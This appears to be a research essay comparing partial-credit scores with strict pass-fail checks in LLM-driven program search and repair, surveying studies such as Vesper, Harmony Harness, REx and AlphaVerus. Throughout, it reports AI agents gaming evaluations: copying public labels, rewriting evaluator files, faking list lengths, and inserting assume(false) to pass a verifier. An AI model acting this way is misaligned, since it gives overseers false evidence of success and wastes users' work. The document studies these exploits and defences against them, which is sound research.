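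Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search meaningless. Their system, Vesper, uses coding agents to generate candidates. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Vesper bars candidates judged to be exploits from becoming parents.

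This works only if the reviewer misses very few exploits. In the second row of the table, the ratio of exploits to honest candidates grows about 20-fold each round. A reviewer that catches 90% of exploits reduces this to twofold growth, so the exploits still take over, but more slowly. They die out only if the reviewer misses fewer than one in 20. This calculation also assumes that the reviewer judges each candidate independently. If it overlooks an exploit because the trick is subtle, it will probably overlook the exploit's descendants too.

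Selection over many rounds may matter less when an LLM writes the programs. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems on 16 tasks, with 100 rounds per run. They traced each run's best program back to the starting program and found a median chain of six edits on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest problems. That leaves few steps for assembling a solution or an exploit. An LLM can also write a whole lookup table in one edit, so it may not need partial credit to produce one.

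### Strict checks with holes

A strict check protects a search only if exploits that pass it are impossible or much harder to find than honest solutions. If one sample in 100,000 is an honest solution that passes and one in 1,000 is an exploit that passes, about 99% of the passes are exploits.

Partial credit could make this better or worse, depending on which kind of success it makes more common:

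| Effect of partial credit | Exploits that pass, per 100,000 | Honest passes, per 100,000 | Share of passes that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Both become 10 times as common | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Only exploits become 10 times as common | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Only honest passes become 100 times as common | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Partial credit therefore makes gaming more or less of a problem depending on which it speeds up more, exploits or honest solutions. When the search rarely finds an honest solution, partial credit that guides it towards one can help more than a strict check that gives partial exploits no credit.

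Program repair has already provided an example of a strict check that can be gamed. RSRepair searched without partial credit, yet many of its patches passed weak tests by deleting part of the program. A single random edit was often enough to produce such a patch, so the search did not need to build up to it in small steps.

LLM agents can find complete exploits just as easily when they can access the answers. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that predicts a yes-or-no label from census data. The agents had 600 labeled training examples and 200 labeled public evaluation examples. Another 200 examples stayed hidden. After each attempt, a simulated user reported the accuracy on the public examples and asked for an improvement.

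All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the public examples within ten rounds but averaged about 81% on the hidden ones. In every run, the agent had used the public labels as a shortcut. A strict check requiring perfect public accuracy would have accepted all ten exploits. It would probably also have rejected every program that didn't use the shortcut, since 81% is closer to what such a program can achieve on this task.

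AlphaEvolve's users have reported exploits of this kind. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports a study of 11 mathematicians that covers more than 2,300 experiments over three months. It describes exploits, which it calls reward hacking, as a frequent failure but gives no rate. In one case, a program created its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length". If the score is the length of a list, a false length raises a graded score and also passes any test for beating a record.

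AlphaEvolve could not change the evaluation function, so such exploits had to work through what the programs returned. Before a run, an LLM checked each experiment's setup for known loopholes and caught many of the common ones, but new exploits still appeared during the runs. One user said that when the search seemed to be doing well, often "it was cheating".

The study also reports that scores sometimes rose by chance, or by amounts within rounding error, without any real progress. A strict check would mostly avoid this problem because it ignores such gains unless one happens to cross the threshold, whereas a graded score counts each one as an improvement. The evidence comes from interviews, messages and logs of experiments that the mathematicians designed for their own research. Nobody ran the same problems with strict checks, so the study can't show whether these users would have encountered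 fewer exploits with them.

A stronger generator should find more legitimate solutions, but it may also find more exploits, so the share of passes that are exploits may not fall. Ishibashi and colleagues report that more capable models, such as GPT-5.2, exploited the evaluation more often. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger experiment with 13 models, where GPT-5.4 exploited the score in 97.1% of its runs and Llama 3.3 70B never did.

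### A perfect security score

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) report a perfect score that turned out to be meaningless. They searched for harnesses that would help a language model write secure programs. Each task gave the model a C or C++ project with a piece of code missing for it to fill in. The evaluator then ran functional tests, followed by a known attack, and recorded a pass or fail for each.

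Each harness was scored on the share of tasks where the code worked, the share where it blocked the attack, and the share where it did both. On the 30 tasks used for the search, the starting harness produced code that did both 46.7% of the time. One version of the search produced a harness that scored 100% on all three, but when Yu and colleagues read the records of its work, they found that the code was not secure.

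A program can get a perfect score by blocking the known attack without removing the weakness behind it. Suppose a program crashes when it receives a name longer than 1,000 characters, and the known attack sends a name of 5,000 characters. A version that rejects names of exactly 5,000 characters blocks the attack but still crashes on a name of 4,999. A program could also disable the code the attack reaches, and it would still pass everything if no functional test uses that code. These examples are hypothetical, since Yu and colleagues do not describe how the winning harness got its score.

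They do rule out tampering with the evaluator, because each evaluation ran in an isolated container without network access and the system restored the scoring files after every edit. When they removed these protections in another test, the agent immediately targeted the evaluation file and the run reported 100% on every measure. A strict check would not have prevented that either, because a program that can rewrite its evaluator can also make it return "pass".

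The search behind the empty score differed from the standard version in two ways. The LLM that edited the harness could read the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any new harness whose share of functional passes did not fall. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule because it relied on scores from the same tasks the LLM was trying to improve on. But their main system also selected harnesses by their scores on those tasks, and the acceptance rule did not depend on security. The error output may have mattered more, since it could show the LLM what each test checked. Because both changes were made together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

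This case counts against strict checks as much as against partial credit, because the fault was in what the checks measured. Every task had a strict check, and a harness that passes all 30 tasks would also pass a strict check on the whole set.

### Partial gains that do not carry over

The same experiments give a better example of credit for an incomplete shortcut. For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system that improves a coding agent by rewriting its code. Several of its harnesses hard-coded faults that were common in the search tasks. One assumed that every task involved reading past the end of a block of memory while decoding text. That assumption was right often enough on the search tasks for the search to accept the harness.

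The security scores show how little this was worth elsewhere. The table gives the improvement over the starting harness, in percentage points, on the search tasks and on 30 held-out tasks with unfamiliar types of crash:

| System | Gain on search tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Meta-Harness, selecting for function and security | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| Harmony Harness | 36.6 | 20.0 |

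A strict check that required a harness to block the attack on all 30 search tasks would have given these shortcuts no credit, but it would also have given none to the best harness in the table, which blocked the attack on 93.3% of them. The held-out tasks were meant to be different, so some of the improvement lost on them probably reflects specialisation rather than gaming. Each group had only 30 tasks, so a difference of 3.3 points is a single task.

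Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar loss in searches for single programs. Ten of their tasks came from programming contests that give graded scores instead of a pass or fail. They took the programs that had set a new best score on the public tests and rescored them on the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their scored problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's private result improved by 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

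One possible reason is that a graded score rewards small adjustments. The most common type of edit in these runs changed numbers in a program, such as how long a search step runs, without changing its method. Such edits were 1.32 times as common among programs that set a new best score as among edits in general. Adjusting a number to suit the public tests can raise the score a little at a time without any trick that a reviewer would flag. Pelleriti and colleagues did not test whether these edits caused the losses on private tests, so this link is an inference.

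The rescored sample was also small, with 30 pairs of run and problem across the four systems, or seven or eight per system if they were evenly divided. At that size, 30% is two or three problems. Search can also overfit a strict check when there are few tests. No run used a strict check, so we don't know how much of the overfitting came from the graded score and how much from the small set of public tests.

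### How much depends on what the agent can see

The larger experiment by Chen and colleagues ran each of 13 models three times on 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from public competitions, for a total of 1,326 runs. Each run lasted up to 30 rounds, and the user kept demanding a higher score on public examples whose labels were in the agent's files. Another LLM looked for rounds where the agent used those labels as a shortcut.

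Chen and colleagues report such behaviour in 403 runs, or 30%, though they give the number as 462 in their conclusion. When checked against human reviewers, the LLM missed 15 exploitative rounds and wrongly flagged 2, so the true rate may be higher.

The two main exploits would fare differently under a strict check. The GPT models copied the public labels into their answers in 94.1% of their exploitative rounds. A full copy produces a perfect public score, so it would pass any threshold. The Claude models more often trained on the public labels, doing so in 70.8% of their exploitative rounds. This can raise the score while leaving some answers wrong, so a strict check would probably have rejected some of these exploits.

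The instructions made an enormous difference. Chen and colleagues tested three versions with four models on three tasks, with one run for each combination:

| Instructions about the public labels | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 12 of 12 |
| A note to treat the labels as held-out test data | 9 of 12 |
| An explicit ban on using the labels for training, tuning or prediction | 1 of 12 |

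The user's tone also affected the rate of exploits. With polite requests, 3 of 12 runs included an exploit by the fifth round. With angry demands for a better score, 9 of 12 did, but with abusive messages only 5 of 12 did. The scores were graded to the same degree throughout, yet the rate of exploits changed by a factor of 12 with the instructions and a factor of three with the tone. If two benchmarks differ in their instructions, we can infer little about their scoring from a difference in their exploit rates.

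The most important confound is probably whether the agent can see the scoring code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench (about 30%) but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST (about 0.7%). RE-Bench has open-ended research tasks, such as making a program run faster, and gives them graded scores. HCAST has a wider mix of mostly shorter tasks, many scored as success or failure.

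METR pointed to the model's access to the scoring function, rather than to graded scoring, as the cause of this difference. On RE-Bench, the model could read the whole function, while on HCAST it often got only a description of how METR would score its work. The tasks also differed in length and difficulty. Honest progress on a hard research task is slow, so a search gains relatively more from exploits, whatever form the score takes.

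Two studies used a graded score for circle packing. Ishibashi and colleagues found enough exploits with Vesper to compare models, while Oved and colleagues found none in 120 runs. Vesper's agents could edit any file in their copy of the project, including the evaluation code. Oved and colleagues used different search systems and mostly a smaller model, so access to the evaluator may not explain the whole difference.

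A search can still overfit without access to the evaluator. In the contest problems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the generator had only limited access to the evaluator, but its scores on public tests did not reliably hold up on private ones. Hiding the scoring code can prevent a program from copying answers or rewriting the evaluator, but the search still gets some information about the tests from each score.

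### Experiments that change only the score

To isolate the effect of partial credit, an experiment would have to run two searches with the same generator, tasks, tests, instructions and computing budget. One search would receive the share of tests each candidate passed, and the other only whether the candidate passed them all. Researchers would then use held-out tests and a code review to count the exploits each search produced. Neither METR's contrast nor any other study described here does this.

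Yu and colleagues came closest when they compared several rules for accepting new harnesses and kept the rest of the system the same. One rule used a weighted sum of the functional and security scores, so every gain in security counted. Another rejected any harness whose security score was below a fixed minimum and treated the rest as equally secure.

The share of search tasks on which the code blocked the attack rose from 56.7% to 73.3% with the weighted sum, but reached only 60.0% with the hard limit. The functional score was 70.0% in both cases. Yu and colleagues explain that the hard limit gave the search no reason to improve security further once a harness had met it.

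The 13.3-point difference is four tasks out of 30. It suggests that a pass-fail requirement guides a search less well, but the comparison did not include a count of exploits or a test of these harnesses on held-out tasks. Some of the extra security under the weighted sum may therefore have been no more real than the perfect score.

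## Scoring rules that combine partial credit with a strict check

A search can use partial credit and a strict check together if its score never ranks a candidate that fails the check above one that passes. Otherwise the search may build on failing candidates when it already has a solution, and may even return a failing candidate.

The share of tests passed meets this requirement on its own, because only a full pass scores 1. The score can fail to meet it if the evaluator adds something else, such as speed, program length or a judge's rating. For example, a program that passes 90% of its tests and earns 0.2 for speed scores 1.1, while a slow program that passes them all and earns nothing for speed scores only 1.

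### Partial credit as a tie-breaker

Google Cloud gives AlphaEvolve's users the example of a program that plays a tournament. Counting only the matches it wins leaves many candidates tied, so the guide adds the share of available points that the program scored:

score = matches won + *w* × (points scored / points possible)

The weight *w* must be below 1. Suppose candidate A wins three matches with 10% of the points, and candidate B wins two with 95%:

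| Weight | A's score | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.5 | 3.05 | 2.475 | A |
| *w* = 2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | B |

Like the judge's score that broke ties between code patches, the points can't outweigh a whole win when *w* is below 1. This is true only because the formula uses the points as a share. If B had scored 40 points and the formula used the raw number, it would add 20 to B's score even at *w* = 0.5.

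A very small weight also makes candidates with equal wins hard to tell apart. At *w* = 0.0001, their scores would differ only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Google Cloud warns that an LLM given scores in its prompt may not distinguish such close values, and suggests rescaling scores to a range such as 0 to 100.

The scoring formula ranks the candidates but doesn't determine how much more often the search selects the higher-scoring one. At *w* = 0.5, A scores 0.575 higher than B. Under FunSearch's selection formula, A would be about 300 times as likely as B to become a parent at a temperature of 0.1, but less than twice as likely at a temperature of 1.

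A tie-breaker also has the most influence when the main score does little to separate the candidates. Early in a search, when no candidate has won a match, the share of points is the whole score. If reckless play scores many points but loses matches, the search will favour reckless programs until one of them wins, however small *w* is. Google Cloud therefore also requires that the extra signal rise and fall with the true objective.

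### Three ways to rank failures

Suppose we are searching for a fast program that passes five tests, and speed earns between 0 and 10 points. The table compares three scoring rules. The first ranks programs that pass all five tests above those that don't, then sorts by tests passed, then by speed. The second, a hard gate, gives every program that fails a test the same large negative score. The third, a soft penalty, subtracts 3 points from the speed score for each failed test.

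| Candidate | Tests passed | Speed | Strict result first | Hard gate | Soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 2 | 1st | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 7 | 2nd | −10,000 | 4 |
| C | 4 of 5 | 1 | 3rd | −10,000 | −2 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 3 | 4th | −10,000 | −12 |

The soft penalty fails to enforce the requirement. B gains 5 points over A for speed and loses only 3 for its failed test, so it ranks above A. A search guided by this score may favor solutions that skip whatever the slowest test requires. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* describes this risk and advises users to raise the penalty substantially. If that doesn't work, it suggests stating in the problem description that solutions that break the constraint are invalid regardless of their score.

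The penalty needed depends on the rest of the score. Here speed is worth at most 10 points, so a penalty of 11 per failed test is always enough. A would then score 2, B −4, C −10 and D −52, the same order as under the first rule. If the points for speed had no upper limit, no fixed penalty would always be enough. Heavy penalties can also make the search too greedy. With FunSearch's formula and a temperature of 1, passing one more test at the same speed would make a candidate about 60,000 times as likely to become a parent.

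The gate keeps A ranked first but gives the other three the same score, although B needs one repair and D may need a complete rewrite.

Ranking by the strict result first avoids both problems, but it can make a search conservative. Suppose A uses an old method that can't get any faster, and B uses a new one with a single bug. Once slow, correct programs fill the list of parents, the search drops B before its bug is fixed. The rule also ranks any program that wrongly passes the check above every genuine but incomplete attempt. Reserving a few places for promising failures would help keep programs like B in the search, but only a better check would address false passes.

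The first rule needs a formula if the search selects by the size of scores instead of their order. For example, a program that fails any test can score the share of tests it passes, and one that passes them all can score 1 + *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is its speed. A then scores 1.67, B and C score 0.8 each, and D scores 0. Failures always score below 1, and full passes score at least 1 but less than 2, however fast they are. B and C tie because they pass the same share of tests and speed counts only for full passes.

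### When to use a gate and when to use a penalty

Google Cloud recommends both strict checks and partial credit, sometimes for the same candidate. Its *Quantify the optimization target* tells users to keep correctness "as a hard gate, not part of the reward function", and calls this the main defence against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests. It says even hard constraints work better as soft penalties based on how close a candidate is to satisfying them. It also recommends penalizing gaming with a score of −10,000 or −100,000.

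An evaluator can avoid part of the conflict by separating different kinds of failure. The guide describes three levels of testing. The first checks that the code runs and is safe to run, and a candidate that fails gets the large negative score. The second measures correctness and gives credit for each test passed. The third measures performance. Partial credit would mean little at the first level, since a program that doesn't compile has no behaviour to grade, and a program that breaks a security rule should not be run.

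The conflict remains for programs that run but give some wrong answers, and the best choice for them depends on how often the generator produces correct candidates. If a search starts from a working program and 70% of edits leave it correct, a gate gives the same score to only the other 30%, and the search can still follow the graded scores of the rest. If only one candidate in a thousand is correct, the gate gives the other 999 the same score. The Olympiad tiling search used a graded penalty for wrongly covered squares, which are hard to avoid, and an infinite penalty for overlapping tiles, which are easy to avoid.

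A gate is safer than a penalty when a candidate can raise its score by breaking the constraint, as when a program saves time by skipping required work. A penalty is more useful when the search has to pass through invalid candidates to reach a valid one. In both cases, a strict check can still confirm that the winner is valid.

A gate also discards information that could help with repairs. Google Cloud says that AlphaEvolve ignores programs with the large negative score, and that their failure logs help people find bugs but do not guide the search. In Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the evaluator lists each penalty separately for candidates that pass the gate, so its feedback to the LLM shows that a score of 4 came from a speed of 7 and one failed test.

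Weighted sums are also sensitive to the units of each measure. Suppose the starting program handles 200 requests per second with an accuracy of 0.80. If the score adds the two numbers, ten more requests per second count 100 times as much as raising the accuracy to 0.90. Google Cloud's remedy is to divide each measure by its starting value. The extra requests then add 0.05 to the score, and the higher accuracy adds 0.125. The user still has to decide how much weight to give each measure, which Google Cloud expects to take two or three trial runs.

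Some users can avoid choosing weights by turning one goal into a limit. They might look for the fastest program under a memory limit of 1 gigabyte, then repeat the search with limits of 2 and 4 gigabytes. This shows how much faster the programs get with each increase in memory, but it requires several searches.

### How REx chooses which program to repair

*Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces REx, a method for repairing faulty programs with an LLM. REx uses partial credit to choose which program to repair next and stops only when a program passes every test. Each repair creates a new program that could be repaired in turn, so REx has to choose between the program that passes the most tests and one that it has tried to repair fewer times.

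It treats this as a question about probability: how likely is a repair of this program to pass every test? For each program it keeps a Beta distribution, which describes uncertain beliefs about a number between 0 and 1. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and becomes narrower as *a* and *b* grow. REx uses

Beta(1 + *Ch*, 1 + *C*(1 − *h*) + *N*)

where *h* is the share of tests the program passes, *N* is the number of failed repairs so far, and *C* sets how much weight the test share gets. The search then works like this:

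1. Draw one random number from each program's distribution.
2. Have the LLM repair the program with the highest number, and show it a test that the program fails.
3. If the new program passes every test, return it.
4. If not, add 1 to the parent's *N* and put the new program in the pool with an *N* of zero.

The mean of the distribution is (1 + *Ch*)/(2 + *C* + *N*). The paper prints 2*C* instead of *C* in the denominator, but that does not follow from its own distribution. With *C* = 20, the beliefs about two programs look like this:

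| Share of tests passed | Failed repairs | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | Beta(17, 5) | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 12 | Beta(17, 17) | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 20 | Beta(17, 25) | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0 | Beta(9, 13) | 0.41 |

When both programs are new, the weaker one gets the higher draw only about once in 180 attempts. After 12 failed repairs of the stronger one, the weaker one gets the higher draw about a quarter of the time, and after 20 the two are almost equally likely to get it. The share of tests passed serves as a first guess, and the results of the strict check gradually replace it. This is useful when a program is nearly correct but very hard to finish.

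The protection is incomplete because REx counts failures separately for each program. If 12 repairs of the stronger program all produce programs that also pass 80% of the tests, the pool gains 12 new programs, each with a mean of 0.77. The search can then stay with the same flawed approach for a long time. A partial exploit could persist in the same way.

Tang and colleagues tested REx with GPT-4 on contest programming, visual puzzles and loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a program repeats a loop and help prove the program correct. REx matched the best competing methods with about half as many LLM calls on the hardest contest problems, and with a half to a fifth as many on loop invariants. It found valid invariants for 28 of 38 loops (73.7%), compared with 60.5% for a specialised solver.

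The savings were smaller on the puzzles, and REx saved nothing on introductory contest problems. On those problems, always repairing the program that passed the largest share of tests ranked first among the methods and settings that Tang and colleagues tried, while REx with *C* = 20 ranked eleventh. REx with *C* = 20 ranked first on the hardest contest problems, but it eventually solved only slightly more of them than the alternatives did, so its main benefit was finding solutions sooner.

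### An independent test of REx

Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, compared REx with other selection rules on the same set of candidate repairs. They had an LLM propose three edits to each faulty Python program, then three to each revised program, to a depth of four, which gives up to 120 revisions per starting program. They generated and tested the revisions in advance, then let each rule choose the order in which to reveal them. Each of the 5,001 starting programs in this comparison had at least one fix among its revisions.

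| How the search chose the next revision | Average revisions until a full pass |
|---|---|
| CodeTriage, which reads the failure and the proposed edit | 11.54 |
| AB-MCTS, which uses test shares and the history of the search | 14.59 |
| REx | 14.92 |
| At random | 16.54 |
| From the program with the highest test share | 17.01 |

REx needed 10% fewer revisions than random choice, a much smaller reduction than in most of Tang and colleagues' experiments. The limit of three edits per program may have reduced its advantage, because REx is designed to return to a good program any number of times. The last row is weaker evidence against the test share than it seems. On 99.7% of the starting programs, the rule in that row made the same choices as one that always went deeper, so the result may reflect the effect of going deeper more than the effect of the scores.

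Programs that pass the same share of tests can need very different amounts of work. CodeTriage, a system by Sharony and colleagues, therefore uses a small language model to estimate how many more revisions each proposed edit would need before the program passes every test. The small model learned to do this from earlier repair trees, and the LLM that writes the repairs stays unchanged.

CodeTriage turns these estimates into a priority. If *b* revisions remain, it averages the probabilities of a full pass within one revision, within two, and so on up to *b*. Suppose three revisions remain. Edit X has a 30% chance of leading to a full pass within one revision and no chance later, so its priority is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.30. Edit Y has a 10% chance within one revision, 30% within two and 60% within three. Its priority is 0.33, so CodeTriage tries Y first. This priority is a form of partial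 credit defined by the strict check, because it predicts only how soon a full pass will come.

The text mattered more than the numbers. On a separate set of trees, the full model needed an average of 11.80 revisions, while a version given only four numbers, including the test share, needed 17.14.

CodeTriage's advantage shrank when Sharony and colleagues used it with 11 other LLMs, including on programs that might have no reachable fix. Within 16 revisions, it solved 84.8% of the programs, compared with 83.8% for REx. The first revision solved nearly half of them under either rule, which left less for any selection rule to improve.

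### Degrees of satisfaction from a model checker

A formal verifier can prove that a program meets its specification in every case, but it normally returns only pass or fail. Researchers have found several ways to get partial credit from a verifier without weakening the final check.

Katz and Peled (2008), in *Model Checking-Based Genetic Programming with an Application to Mutual Exclusion*, evolved programs that let two processes share a resource. The processes run at the same time, and they must never use the resource together. Neither should have to wait for ever. A model checker examines every order in which their steps could happen, and Katz and Peled used its records to grade how badly a program fails. They imagined a hostile scheduler that decides which process moves next and tries to break each rule:

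| What the scheduler must do to break the rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the program always breaks it | 0 |
| Make a limited number of bad choices, after which failure is certain | 70 |
| Keep making bad choices for ever | 80 |
| It can't break the rule | 100 |

A program belongs in the second row if both processes can get stuck waiting for each other, and in the third if a process waits forever only when the other always goes first. Katz and Peled chose the numbers so that partly satisfying two rules (140 points or more) is worth more than fully satisfying one. The overall score is the average over all the rules.

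In the harder versions of the task, a simple average would give at least 86 out of 100 to a program that lets each process use the resource at any time. Such a program never makes a process wait, so it satisfies six of the seven rules, but it breaks the most important one. Katz and Peled therefore put the rules in order and gave no credit for later ones until a program fully satisfied the earlier ones, which added a strict check to the partial-credit score. Many of the random starting programs scored zero as a result, but enough others passed the check for the search to continue.

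They also subtracted 0.1 points for each element of a program, to keep programs short. This breaks the requirement that a full pass always rank first. One program in their runs satisfied every rule except one, which it satisfied to the third level, and it scored 94.34. By the same formula, a correct program with 57 elements would score 94.30. Katz and Peled avoided the problem by marking full passes separately. In *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (2014), their search accepts a program that meets the whole specification even if its score isn't perfect.

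The program that scored 94.34 became correct after two more changes. The first added a line that did nothing useful yet and slightly lowered the score by making the program longer. The second changed a condition elsewhere, which solved the problem in combination with the added line. A search that always rejected lower scores would have discarded the first change, but this one chose survivors at random, giving higher-scoring programs a better chance.

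The search succeeded in 40% of runs on the easiest version of the task, and in 6% and 7% on two harder ones. The average number of programs tested per run was between about 157,000 and 282,000, depending on the version. That is roughly 390,000 programs per success on the easiest version and around 4 to 5 million on the others.

Katz and Peled report no runs with a plain pass-fail verdict, so these figures do not show how much the grading helped. They mention that two other ways of grading the model checker's results led to no solutions, so finer scores alone were not enough. In a summary of their later tool, *MCGP*, they say the main challenge is making the score reflect how far a program is from a correct one. Katz and Peled designed their score by hand, while CodeTriage is meant to learn that distance from examples.

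### Counterexamples as new tests

A verifier that rejects a program can usually supply a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. Krawiec, Błądek and Swan (2017), in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, used these inputs as tests. The search scores programs by how many of the collected tests they pass, and a solver checks promising programs against the full specification. When the solver rejects a program, the search adds the counterexample to the tests.

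Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, and the only test so far is (5, 3):

1. A program that always returns the first number passes. The solver rejects it and supplies (2, 7), where it returns 2 instead of 7.
2. With both tests in place, that program scores 1 out of 2. The search then finds a program that returns the first number if it is above 2 and the second otherwise, which passes both tests.
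3. The solver rejects this one too, and supplies (4, 9).
4. When a program finally compares the two numbers, the solver finds no counterexample and the search stops.

Each new test targets a shortcut that the search has just found, and partial credit becomes more detailed as tests accumulate. At the start, though, there are few tests, so many candidates tie, and later many of the tests may target the same kind of mistake. Krawiec and colleagues report that their method usually found correct programs faster, and with fewer tests, than the methods they compared it with.

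REx also makes use of failed tests, by showing them to the LLM, but its set of tests stays the same.

### AlphaVerus and verified Rust programs

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, combined an LLM with Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust. The LLM receives a specification and has to write both the program and the hints that Verus needs to prove it correct. AlphaVerus first samples many programs. If none passes, it repairs them in rounds, and it gives more repair attempts to programs with higher scores. The score is

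(*v* − α*e* − β*m*) / (*v* + *u*)

where *v* is the number of functions that Verus has verified, *u* the number it has not, *e* the number of errors and *m* the number of warnings. The constants α and β set how much errors and warnings count. With two verified functions, one unverified function, one error and α = 0.5, a program scores (2 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5.

The search stops when Verus accepts a whole program or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. In the example, adding seven trivial functions that Verus can verify immediately would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.85 without bringing the difficult function any closer to a proof. Such padding could waste repair attempts, but the program would still fail because Verus must accept all of it.

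Aggarwal and colleagues compared several ways of using 256 repair attempts with the Llama 3.1 70B model on verified versions of HumanEval (85 functions) and MBPP (78 programs).

| Method | HumanEval solved | MBPP solved |
|---|---|---|
| 256 samples, no repairs | 27.1% | 59.1% |
| One round of repairs | 29.4% | 61.5% |
| Eight rounds, with no preference for high scores | 29.4% | 62.8% |
| Eight rounds, always taking the highest score first | 28.2% | 61.5% |
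| Eight rounds, favouring high scores but keeping others | 32.9% | 65.7% |

The third and last rows differ mainly in whether the search uses the scores, so comparing them comes close to isolating the value of partial credit. On HumanEval they differ by three functions out of 85, which could partly be chance. Always taking the highest score first did slightly worse than having no preference, though only by one function on HumanEval. These results fit REx's approach of favouring high scores without always choosing the highest.

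AlphaVerus also needed filters to catch programs that exploited gaps in its strict check. Before solving these benchmarks, it collected examples by translating programs from Dafny, an older language for verified code. For these translations, the LLM wrote the specifications too, so it could make them too easy to satisfy. It could also write `assume(false)`, a debugging statement that makes Verus accept any program. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the filters, one program containing this statement entered the collection. The LLM copied the statement, and soon every new translation used it.

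Banning the statement was not enough, because the LLM then left gaps in the specifications. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore used another LLM call to try to satisfy each new specification with a trivial program, such as one that always returns an empty list. If Verus accepted the trivial program, AlphaVerus discarded the translation.
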